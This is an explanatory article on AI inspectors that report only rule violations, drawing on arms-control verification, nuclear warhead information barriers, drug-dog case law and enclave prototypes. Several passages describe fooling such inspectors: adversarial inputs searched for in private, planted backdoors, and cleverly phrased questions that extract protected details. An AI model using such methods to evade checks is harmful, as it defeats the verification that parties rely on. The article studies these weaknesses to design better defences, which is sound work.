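# AI inspectors that report only violations of agreed rules

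## What is an AI inspector that reports only violations, and why would anyone want one?

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines a party's confidential data or site and releases only a narrow output that the parties agreed on beforehand. In the simplest case this output, called the verdict, is a single bit that indicates whether there was a violation. The inspected party is the side whose conduct the system checks, and the inspecting party is the side that wants assurance (technical papers call them the prover and the verifier). Such inspectors are still mostly proposals. Researchers have suggested them for regulators who audit companies and for rival states that want to hold each other to limits on AI development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few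 years, given serious effort, purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

### Inspection gives away secrets

An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also shows inspectors things they shouldn't know, so governments either refuse it or settle for a weak one. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that has to reveal where its military bases are to show that they don't contain a weapon. A rival can later target those bases.

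Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* to explain why states seldom agree to limit arms. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships were more successful in those years because spies could count the ships without permission.

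Their model makes the trade-off exact. State B may arm in secret while state A watches. In each period B's effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ; if it fails, A still detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here δ discounts the future, S is the value that the deal saves the two states, W is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, and V is what B gets after the deal collapses. The left side is what B could lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But they also give A more information about B's forces, which worsens B's prospects in any conflict that starts before B has armed, and A may break the deal to exploit that advantage. An AI inspector that reports only violations is meant to raise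 τ without worsening those prospects.

An AI inspector that reports only violations would not remove every obstacle to agreement. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and Khrushchev offered three. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Each government had based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's advice, so a better instrument might have narrowed the dispute without ending it.

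### One inspection, from data to verdict

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every AI training run above 10^26 operations. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, usually on thousands of chips, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A cluster of 20,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second performs 10^19 a second and reaches that threshold after about 116 days.

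Daley works through almost the same case for the United States and China. A monitor checking whether a run stayed under the threshold might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The monitor would then also learn how fast the other state can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

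The two states first sign a checking specification, which fixes the model, prompts, code, inputs and permitted outputs. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) sketches a domestic version. A business and its regulator agree on a model and a prompt that asks whether the business stores private user data dangerously. The model gets access to the code and the database, but only a YES or NO answer can be released.

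*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a full inspection sequence, and the rule on undeclared training fits into it fairly easily. Long before anyone suspects a violation, small devices on the data centre's network cables compute hashes of the traffic that passes. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* explains that a hash is a single number calculated from a file, always the same for the same file and completely different if one letter changes. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, which let it detect later changes to the records without seeing what the records contain. The inspected state keeps the records themselves, along with a list of what it claims each stretch of traffic was.

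Later the inspecting state alone picks some hashes and demands the records behind them. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* describes a similar scheme in which the inspecting state may choose by coin flip. The inspected state feeds the records into isolated computers inside its own facility, so nothing confidential leaves the building. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the inspected state fails immediately. Otherwise the computers re-run the claimed computations to check the recorded results.

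The AI inspector can begin judging only at that point. Suppose the records show three jobs on the 20,000-chip cluster, each 40 days long and under its own project name. Each used about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. But the second and third jobs each started from the parameters saved by the job before, so the three were a single undeclared run of slightly more than 10^26 operations. The inspector sends the verdict "violation" over a channel that both states can monitor, and the operators wipe the machine. In Cankaya's design, the verdict might also include the hashes of the suspicious records, so that both sides know where to look. The inspecting state does not receive the code, the data or the model.

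An inspector can raise a false alarm, by reporting a breach that did not happen, or miss a violation, by failing to report one that did. Coe and Vaynman's model allows only for missed violations, since its signal never indicates a violation when a state is complying. Real equipment can also produce false alarms. Cankaya points out that a failed hash check does not show whether cheating, a cosmic ray or a software fault caused it. Agentic Witnessing, one protocol Cankaya describes, therefore lets the inspector answer "unsure" or "error" as well as "true" or "false".

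The amount of checking needed depends on the opponent. Cankaya assumes a covert cheater, a party that will break the rules only if it expects to escape detection. Such a party stays honest when the chance of detection times the penalty for exposure exceeds the expected gain. Random sampling works well against it. If a fraction p of the records hides a breach and the inspecting state checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 300 checks give a 95% chance, whether the data centre holds a hundred thousand records or a hundred billion.

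A commenter on the LessWrong post of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* doubts that checking a small sample of records would still deter cheating if an AI inspector had to detect forbidden uses, rather than enforce a hard limit on operations or a list of approved models. The doubt is reasonable, because the formula assumes that every check of a bad record finds the breach. If the inspector recognises only one breach in ten, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 26%. If a cheat has a disguise that always works, checking more samples does not help.

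### What a human inspector cannot offer

In bilateral arms control, the inspector usually works for the rival. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspect each other. These inspectors go home knowing whatever they saw, and the usual remedy is a promise to be careful with it. For example, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, a clause of a draft AI treaty, allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in a country and obliges the inspectors to "take absolute care" with what they learn. Data centres pose a further problem because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

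An AI inspector can read what the machines produce at a scale no team of people could manage. Cankaya expects millions of workloads a day to need screening, even with sparse samples. Operators can also erase the inspector, and Shumailov and colleagues require it to be stateless, meaning that it retains nothing from the data it has processed. If it is an open-weight model, one whose parameters are available, each state can test its own copy in advance on invented cases, including some with planted breaches, which no one can do with a human inspector. But Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a cheat with a copy can also search in private for inputs that fool it.

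Duddu and He (2026) warn in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that a model can leak sensitive inputs through its answers even when it runs inside protected hardware. A filter outside the model that passes only two fixed outputs, "violation" or "no violation", leaves far less room for such leaks than a written report would.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that people on every side can inspect a machine's code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose, a guarantee no human inspector can offer. That holds for ordinary programs. With a large AI model, the two states can confirm that they have the same file, byte for byte, but they cannot tell from the bytes how the model will judge a new case.

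### Structured transparency

The general theory behind these inspectors is called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term to mean that a system enforces a prior decision about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing the owner's belongings.

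They trace the usual failures to a few causes. Whoever receives information can copy it. Proving one fact can also mean revealing others. A driver's licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows their name and address, and a birth date cut out of the card would not be convincing. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds that whoever stores a record can edit it before handing it over, which is why commitments are needed. A trusted overseer can get around these problems, but would then know more than anyone else and need oversight too.

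Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts.

| Component | What it secures | Everyday example | Undeclared training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without reading it | The post carries a sealed envelope | The inspecting state never sees the training records |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to the input | An election count does not show who voted for whom | The verdict does not expose the model's design |
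| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | A signature on a letter | The records match the hashes |
| Output verification | The processing followed the rules | A tax auditor checks a company's payroll | The agreed model and prompt produced the verdict |
| Flow governance | No one can change the arrangement alone | A deposit box that needs several keys | Either state can veto a change to the specification |

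Privacy and verification conflict here. A bare "no violation" report protects the inspected state's privacy very well, but it is useless to the inspecting state without the lower three rows of the table.

### Why cryptography alone is not enough

Cryptographers found a way to do without the trusted overseer decades ago. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond the result. The classic example is Yao's millionaires' problem, from 1982, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they own.

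One solution uses garbled circuits, which Shumailov and colleagues describe for a similar task. The two millionaires write the comparison as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn a couple of bits into one. The first millionaire encrypts the truth table of every gate, encrypts her own fortune, and sends both to the second. He gets the keys for the bits of his fortune by oblivious transfer, a procedure that doesn't show her which keys he took. He then works through the encrypted circuit gate by gate to get an encrypted answer, and she supplies the key to decrypt it.

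This would work well for part of the rule on training runs. Given an honest total of operations for every run, a circuit could compare each total with 10^26 and reveal one bit. The three 40-day jobs are harder, because whether they form one run may depend on log files, code and engineers' notes, which someone may have arranged to mislead. Duddu and He observe that circuits of this kind can handle comparisons, thresholds and exact matches but cannot interpret a free-text question.

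One could run the AI model under encryption. Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At a hundred seconds each, a thousand tokens would take more than a day. Encryption may get faster, but the main difficulty would remain. Cryptography can guarantee that a computation followed a given function, but human language is too imprecise to turn "these jobs are really one training run" into a function that captures exactly what the parties meant. Some model has to make that judgement, whether or not it runs under encryption. Shumailov and colleagues concede that the assurance then rests on heuristic assumptions about the model and its surroundings, whereas cryptography could offer proofs.

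The model should not do exact arithmetic itself. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, now an old model, to check whether colourings of a thousand small graphs were valid, it was right only 35% of the time, though it more often wrote correct code for the same check. Newer models would presumably do better, but ordinary code should still add up the operations, while the model decides which jobs to include.

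### What has to be in place

A verdict on the three 40-day jobs can settle a dispute between two rival states only if the rule is checkable, so the specification must define when successive jobs count as one run. Both states must also trust the model, and in particular that neither has planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs its planter knows how to make. They must trust the hardware too. Harack thinks current commercial hardware is probably good enough to protect ordinary business secrets, but would not count on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

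The data must be complete, because an inspector that reads every record from the declared cluster gets no information about an undeclared one. An alarm must lead to a fair procedure that ends, as Cankaya asks, in a finding of either technical error or malice. Otherwise a covert cheater can blame every alarm on a malfunction, or a run of honest malfunctions can wreck the agreement. The two states must also share control over the inspector, because a state that could change the model or its prompts without the other could hide its own breaches.

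## What do earlier systems that gave only a verdict teach?

Since the 1990s, physicists have tried to build machines that examine a nuclear warhead and show only whether it passes a test. Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the need for them by limiting missiles and bombers, which are easier to count (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). A treaty that covered stored warheads, or required states to dismantle them, would be harder to check. An inspector would need to know that a closed container held a real warhead, but the details that would prove it are the ones its owner most wants to hide.

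### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and displays only whether it passes a test. In a nuclear warhead inspection, the host (the state that owns the warhead) places the warhead, usually inside a container, in front of a detector. The detector records the gamma rays and neutrons the warhead emits, which reveal what the material is and how much there is. A computer in a sealed, shielded case compares the reading with the agreed test and turns on a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure, which is all the inspector sees.

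The test can use attributes or a template. An attribute is a property that both sides agree to make public, such as containing at least a certain mass of plutonium. A template is a detailed radiation fingerprint of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the computer checks whether the new item matches it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, point out that once the parties set the attribute thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. The limit of 10^26 operations has the same weakness, as the three 40-day jobs show.

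The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, aimed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check plutonium from Russian and US weapons programmes while its properties stayed classified. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, Russia, the United States and the IAEA chose three attributes for inspectors to check: the presence of plutonium, its mass and its mix of isotopes. The initiative ended when the politics changed in Washington and Moscow. Scientists kept working on the measuring instrument and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

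The US Trusted Radiation Identification System measured how many gamma rays an item gave off at each energy and compared the result with a template, the stored measurement of a reference item. A sister system checked attributes, and its developers tested it in 1999 at Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Sandia National Laboratories' *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007) uses "trusted" to mean that the equipment must both protect the host's classified information and give the inspecting country confidence.

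Britain and Norway then tried the idea between a state that has nuclear weapons and one that doesn't, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first such collaboration on dismantling warheads. Secrecy was a legal duty as well as a military interest, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states get the bomb. The two countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear power. After a preparatory visit in December 2008, the inspecting team followed the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead in June 2009, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. The two countries were still working on their joint information barrier in 2015.

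### Certification and authentication

All these projects faced the same two problems. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must be sure that its measurements are genuine (authentication).

Each side's precautions interfere with the other's. A host will not let an inspector bring a sealed box near a warhead, because the box might store the measurement. If the host supplies the sealed box instead, the inspector has no reason to trust it, because the green light might come on whatever is in the container. Building the box together helps, but Glaser and colleagues note that it will probably stay with the host between inspections, where the host could tamper with it. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host will be reluctant to let the inspector take the box apart, since some of the reading may still be inside.

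Random selection solves part of this problem. In a procedure that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies n copies of the device, the host takes apart all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. The researchers put the chance that a malicious substitution goes unnoticed at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies. This is the chance that, if two copies were altered, they are the two left intact. A single altered copy would be left intact with probability 2/n, or 20% with ten copies, and one may be enough to leak a secret.

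Taking a device apart helps only if the host can recognise what is inside. An information barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have therefore proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues abandoned digital electronics and built a circuit from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which either side can X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of those parts carry the raw signal from the detector.

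The device sends a pulse of neutrons through the object. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the number that arrive in a window of a few microseconds depends on how much uranium-235 was in the way. The circuit counts neutrons in one such window and in another where uranium absorbs little, and blocks everything else. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. Even two counts might reveal something about a warhead, so the host also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam.

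This simplicity makes the circuit less flexible, because someone has to adjust it physically before it can count in a different window. Kowitt and colleagues have no procedure yet for certifying the detector, power supply and cables around the circuit, and they have not tested the circuit against fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

After thirty years, physicists can measure a warhead and report only a pass or a fail, but governments have not agreed on a device that both sides would trust. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. The obstacles are political as well as technical, since the Trilateral Initiative stopped for political reasons.

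### Comparing warheads without recording them

An information barrier has to protect the secret it records. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposes an inspection in which the inspector's equipment never records the secret. The idea comes from the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

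Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the principle with two cups. Alice wants to convince Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles, N, without revealing N. She prepares two buckets out of his sight and says that each contains 100 − N marbles. Bob chooses which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both hold 100, he has learned nothing about N. If the cups held different numbers and Alice had prepared a matching bucket for each, Bob had a 50% chance of choosing the wrong pairing and catching her. Repeating the game makes it very unlikely that she can keep cheating without being caught.

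With warheads, bubbles replace the marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a lasting, visible bubble. The host works out the pattern of bubbles that a genuine warhead would produce when neutrons shine through it. The host then privately loads the detectors with the opposite pattern, with many bubbles where the warhead blocks neutrons and few where it lets them through. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead. After the exposure, every detector behind a genuine warhead should show the same total, as if nothing had been in the way.

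Even the random noise reveals nothing about the warhead. The preloaded count and the new count each follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, so their sum does too, and its average is the agreed total. The inspector could therefore have generated the same numbers without measuring a warhead.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated how well random assignment deters cheating. Suppose that there are n items, of which one is a trusted reference warhead. The host's best strategy is to make all the others fake and to prepare matching detectors for the fakes. The plan works if the one honest set of detectors happens to end up behind the reference warhead, which has a chance of 1/n. Otherwise a mismatch can still slip through the measurement noise with probability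 β. The host's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β at 0.1, that is 19%. A second independent round would bring it below 4%.

They also built a small version with a row of seven detectors and, in place of a warhead, two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. The experiment used no nuclear material. The correct arrangement passed. The test easily detected when they swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. An honest item would produce a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so they recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

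A panel at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory behind the template system, reviewed the 2014 proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues objected in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that the method proves only that the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers. The inspector needs one warhead known to be genuine, perhaps taken from a deployed missile, and has to keep track of it between inspections.

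Their second objection is more serious for secrecy. A passed test reveals nothing, but a failed one shows part of the preloaded pattern, and with it part of the design. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent, since a host who cheats risks exposing secrets. But an honest host can fail too. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the image. If the neutron source doesn't fire, the inspector sees the entire pattern. Small alignment errors that pass each time could also add up over many inspections.

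The panel did like the inspector's right to choose after the host has prepared everything. This right gives the inspector a real part in the measurement without access to the data, and it would work with other kinds of detector.

### A neural network in place of the reference warhead

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes a way to do without the reference warhead. The two sides would train a neural network together on simulated warheads and fakes, then seal it before the inspection.

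In their simulated inspection, a neutron source causes fission in the object's uranium-235. The released neutrons pass through a plastic plate with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has plugged in a pattern that the inspector doesn't know. The plate scrambles the image before it reaches an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. From the bubble counts, the network outputs 1 if the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium for a chain reaction, or 0 if it doesn't. Some of the fakes contained uranium enriched to only 49%, and others were missing 4 kilograms of uranium.

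The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a report from the South China Morning Post, lists three hurdles for the project: training and testing the system on sensitive data, convincing Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets, and persuading other countries to adopt it. The project had cleared only the first. The newspaper described the accuracy as extremely high, but Lyu and colleagues published no error rate and tested the network only on simulations. They showed that the scrambled image no longer looks like a sphere, but they did not prove that nobody could recover the shape from many readings.

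The network's verdict also doesn't establish that an object is a warhead. Lyu and colleagues wanted the network to accept loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core, and they treat this acceptance as evidence that it doesn't depend on secret features of the design. That independence is good for the host, but a host could then present a box of uranium for dismantlement and keep the warhead. By removing the template, they have gone back to checking attributes, so a cheating host again knows which attributes an object needs to pass.

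### The drug dog in American law

The drug-sniffing dog is a much older detector that supposedly gives only a verdict. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered whether a dog's sniff of luggage was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Federal agents had taken a traveller's bags at a New York airport so that a dog could sniff them. The Court decided that the agents had kept the bags too long, but that the sniff itself was not a search, because it revealed only whether the bags contained drugs and nobody had to open them.

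In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied the same reasoning to a dog sniff of a car that police had stopped for speeding. The majority argued that nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband does not invade any legally protected privacy. They distinguished the sniff from aiming a thermal camera at a house, which can also reveal lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath.

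This distinction matters for how two rival states word a verdict. Their agreement allows a training run above 10^26 operations if its owner declares it. A verdict that a particular job exceeded the limit could therefore expose a lawful run, while a verdict that an undeclared run exceeded it would not.

Justice Souter dissented in *Caballes* because dogs make mistakes: "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction." He cited a study, which Illinois itself had relied on, in which dogs gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time in artificial tests, depending on the length of the search. When a dog is wrong, the police open the boot of an innocent driver's car and see whatever is there. Souter argued that the sniff and the search that follows should be judged together, so the claim that they reveal only contraband fails whenever the dog errs. Marleau and colleagues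 found the same weakness in the warhead protocol, which reveals the secrets when a test fails.

The Court returned to the question of errors in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). A dog called Aldo had alerted twice to the same man's truck, but the police had found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. Florida's highest court had wanted records of the dog's field performance, including his false alerts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that as a fixed requirement. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the police usually never find out. If he alerts and they find nothing, he may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. Controlled tests are usually a better guide because the testers know where the drugs are, though a defendant may still dispute them.

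### What carries over to an AI model

The feature that carries over best is that the inspector chooses only after the inspected side has committed itself. In the warhead protocol, the host loads the detectors before it knows where they will go. Similarly, a state whose training records are inspected hands over hashes before it knows which records the other side will demand. Checks should also be easier to repeat, because software can check hundreds of records. Marleau and colleagues expected a single warhead measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that many more than tens of measurements per object would be feasible.

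Hiding the secret before the measurement is harder to copy, because an AI inspector has to read the original logs and notes, while the Chinese network receives only scrambled counts. Like the older information barriers, the AI inspector would therefore hold the secret and have to guard it. It would also run on chips far more complex than the ones the warhead inspectors could not check.

The *Harris* decision supports testing an AI inspector on invented cases with planted violations, because field use would seldom reveal what it had missed. But such tests prove less about a general AI model than about a radiation detector. The ratio that Kowitt and colleagues measure falls steadily as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises, so tests on a thin plate and a thick one roughly predict the result for a plate in between. Language models follow no comparable rule. One that recognises a training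 run split into three jobs may miss the same run split into four, or accept the original three after someone has rewritten the notes.

A one-bit verdict therefore helps more with certification than with authentication, because it limits leaks but doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct. The inspected state also needs the answer to be correct, because a false alarm could bring human inspectors into the building, just as a dog's false alert leads police to search a car. The two states could follow Kowitt and colleagues and give up flexibility for a system that is easier to check. Ordinary code could add up the operations, and the model could answer only one narrow question, such as whether a job started from parameters that an earlier job had saved. The states would then have far fewer kinds of case to test, but the inspector would miss any violation that the question did not cover.

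## What designs have been proposed, and what has been built?

Two prototypes from 2026 build on the Trusted Capable Model Environment, a design that Shumailov and colleagues published in January 2025. In this design, an AI model inside an isolated computer reads the parties' private data and acts as the trusted third party that rivals usually lack.

### Trusted Capable Model Environments

The parties first agree on the model, the prompt, and the limits on inputs and outputs. To settle Yao's millionaires' problem, for example, they might choose Google's open-weight model Gemma and tell it to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. The machine would accept only two 32-bit integers and block any answer except those two words. Two rival states could agree on their question about the three 40-day jobs in the same way, with "violation" and "no violation" as the only permitted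 answers.

Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Statelessness.** The model must forget each inspection. This prevents later leaks, and it also means that the model can't treat a party differently because of an earlier inspection.
- **Controlled information flow.** The parties must fix in advance how information enters and leaves. They must also be able to verify that the machine is using the right model, prompt and limits.
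- **A trustworthy and capable model.** The model has to be good enough at the task, and it has to judge cases as the parties expect.

They think current technology meets these requirements only in part. Their ideal is a chip with the model built permanently into its circuits. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, keep it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to clear its memory.

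In one example, a regulator uses a model to audit how a business stores private data. The model can read the code and the database but cannot change them, and a YES goes to both the regulator and the business. The regulator learns only YES or NO, so it cannot tell whether a NO came from a careful inspection or a careless one.

Cryptography is still the better choice for simple questions. Shumailov and colleagues compare the two methods using a pair of companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each company marks every age group with a one or a zero, and a small garbled circuit counts the groups that both marked with a one. Adding detail, such as narrower age groups, makes the circuit larger and increases the computation it needs. The computation needed to run a model rises much less. But the circuit's guarantee is mathematical, while the model's is heuristic and holds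 only if the model is as capable, and the machine as well isolated, as the parties believe. Shumailov and colleagues also acknowledge that their method replaces one trusted third party with another, though the parties now rely on the model's design instead of somebody's honesty.

Nobody has settled who should run such a machine. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host that all the parties trust, though two rival states may be unable to find one. They add that parties using protected hardware to prove what the machine is running will in practice need an open-weight model and open-source software, because each side must be able to examine everything.

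### An auditor that investigates

A fixed question works well when the parties can predict what a breach will look like. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an auditor with more freedom. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it should answer. The auditor goes through all of the first organisation's data and asks for anything that seems important and missing. It then gives both sides a report covering its conclusions, how good its access was, and whether it encountered attempts to mislead it. Afterwards the data is wiped from the auditor's servers.

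Suppose the inspected state hands over records of the three 40-day jobs but omits the source of the second job's starting parameters. A fixed classifier, which labels whatever it receives "violation" or "no violation", would have to choose a label without that information. Forethought's auditor could ask for the storage logs and, if the state refused, report the refusal. This statement about access is probably the most useful part of the sketch, because a finding of "no violation" means little when the records were poor.

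The extra freedom also makes the auditor harder to trust. Tests on invented cases predict an investigator's behavior less reliably than a classifier's, because an investigator may take a different path through the same records each time. Its requests also reveal to the inspected state which violations it is investigating, and a cheating state could use them to choose which records to alter or delete next. A written report can also leak more than a one-word verdict, so the states could limit the auditor's output to a verdict and a rating of the access it received, chosen from a fixed list such as "complete" or "partial".

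Forethought considers the technology difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability. It suggests starting with lower stakes, such as confirming that a company withheld only legally privileged documents from a lawsuit. It also proposes prototypes that try to detect whether their environment is real or fake. An inspector would need that ability if the inspected state prepared a false archive for it.

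### The auditor in a box

The auditor in a box, an open-source prototype from 2026, is much closer to a fixed classifier. It runs an open-weight model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software it is running, so each party can check that nobody has changed the program.

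An inspection starts with a plan that both parties sign and that neither can change without the other's signature. The plan is a working example of a checking specification. It lists the steps in order. Some steps are ordinary Python code, which the parties approve word for word, and others are instructions to a named model. The parties then send in their data, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The machine checks whether the plan permits the question, then answers it and filters the answer before releasing it.

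One demonstration uses chat logs. A user uploads a batch of her conversations with a chatbot, and the AI company may ask only what share were about work and what share were personal. The machine checks the company's question against the agreed rules, and would reject a question about her politics. A model then sorts the conversations, and a final filter removes personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three. If she uploads 40 conversations, the company might learn that 31 were about work and 9 were personal. If only two were personal, the filter should withhold the result, because a count for so small a group could reveal too much about her.

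Using a model to check whether a question is in scope is a weak point. The company could define "about work" as any conversation that mentions a trade union, and the count would then reveal something the user never agreed to share. Two states would be safer writing the exact question into the specification than relying on a model's check.

The prototype's developers also suggest combining human investigation with a fixed classifier. A human auditor visits an AI company, sees enough of its systems to work out which questions matter, and turns each question into an automatic check that might release one bit of information a week. The auditor returns periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. This would help with breaches that nobody predicted, but rival states would have to admit human auditors, which the AI inspector was meant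 to make unnecessary.

The public demonstration is not secure yet. Anyone can sign in as both parties and read each side's data, and a restart may erase everything. Nobody with a real interest in breaking the protections has tried. The design includes a way to appeal false alarms, but it assumes the enclave is secure.

### Answers in full sentences

Duddu and He tested whether an AI inspector could answer open questions without revealing secrets. They ran three small open-weight models (seven to nine billion parameters each) in an enclave that included an Nvidia H100 AI processor. In one test, a model read a document containing protected details, such as place names, and answered other parties' questions about it.

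Without extra protection, attackers who phrased their questions cleverly got protected details out of two of the three models almost every time. Duddu and He retrained the models to resist such questions. They also had another model, Qwen3-8B, check every answer and rewrite any that leaked protected details. With both defences, at most 5% of answers leaked on average in each test, and accuracy usually fell only slightly. A model needed two or three seconds to answer a question, but the check added almost nine seconds and a rewrite added another 29.

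The reported leak rate may be too low. To count leaks that a simple text search would miss, Duddu and He used a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, the same model that did the filtering, so the count could have missed the same disguised leaks as the filter. Even a 5% rate would be too high for two states if an opponent could keep asking questions, because 20 questions would give a 64% chance of at least one leak, assuming each answer leaks independently.

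Whoever operates the machine may be able to watch which records the inspector reads and guess what it is looking for. To prevent this, Duddu and He had the model read every record in a fixed order and take a short note on each. An observer's chance of picking out a relevant record fell from 63% to 5%. But at about two seconds a record, answering one question about 100,000 records would take more than two days, and Duddu and He consider larger sets prohibitive. Two states using this method at a busy data centre would have to sample the records first.

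### Trials between real organisations

The simplest arrangement doesn't need an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put data about its recommendations on a secure server that used PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Outside researchers wrote their code using invented sample data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and allowed it to run. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion supplied the data and could refuse any question, so this arrangement suits a willing company better than a reluctant one.

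In 2024 OpenMined tried a version with an enclave, working with the AI company Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The aim was to let the institute test a company's model without the institute revealing its questions or the company revealing the model's parameters. The trial used only public material, with GPT-2, a model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's own model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

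A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the questions. Both sides reviewed and approved the code, and could check the enclave's attestation themselves. The real model and questions then went into the enclave over encrypted channels. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, gives a more exact time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for the whole process, with everyone on a call. The transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest working out and approving what to run.

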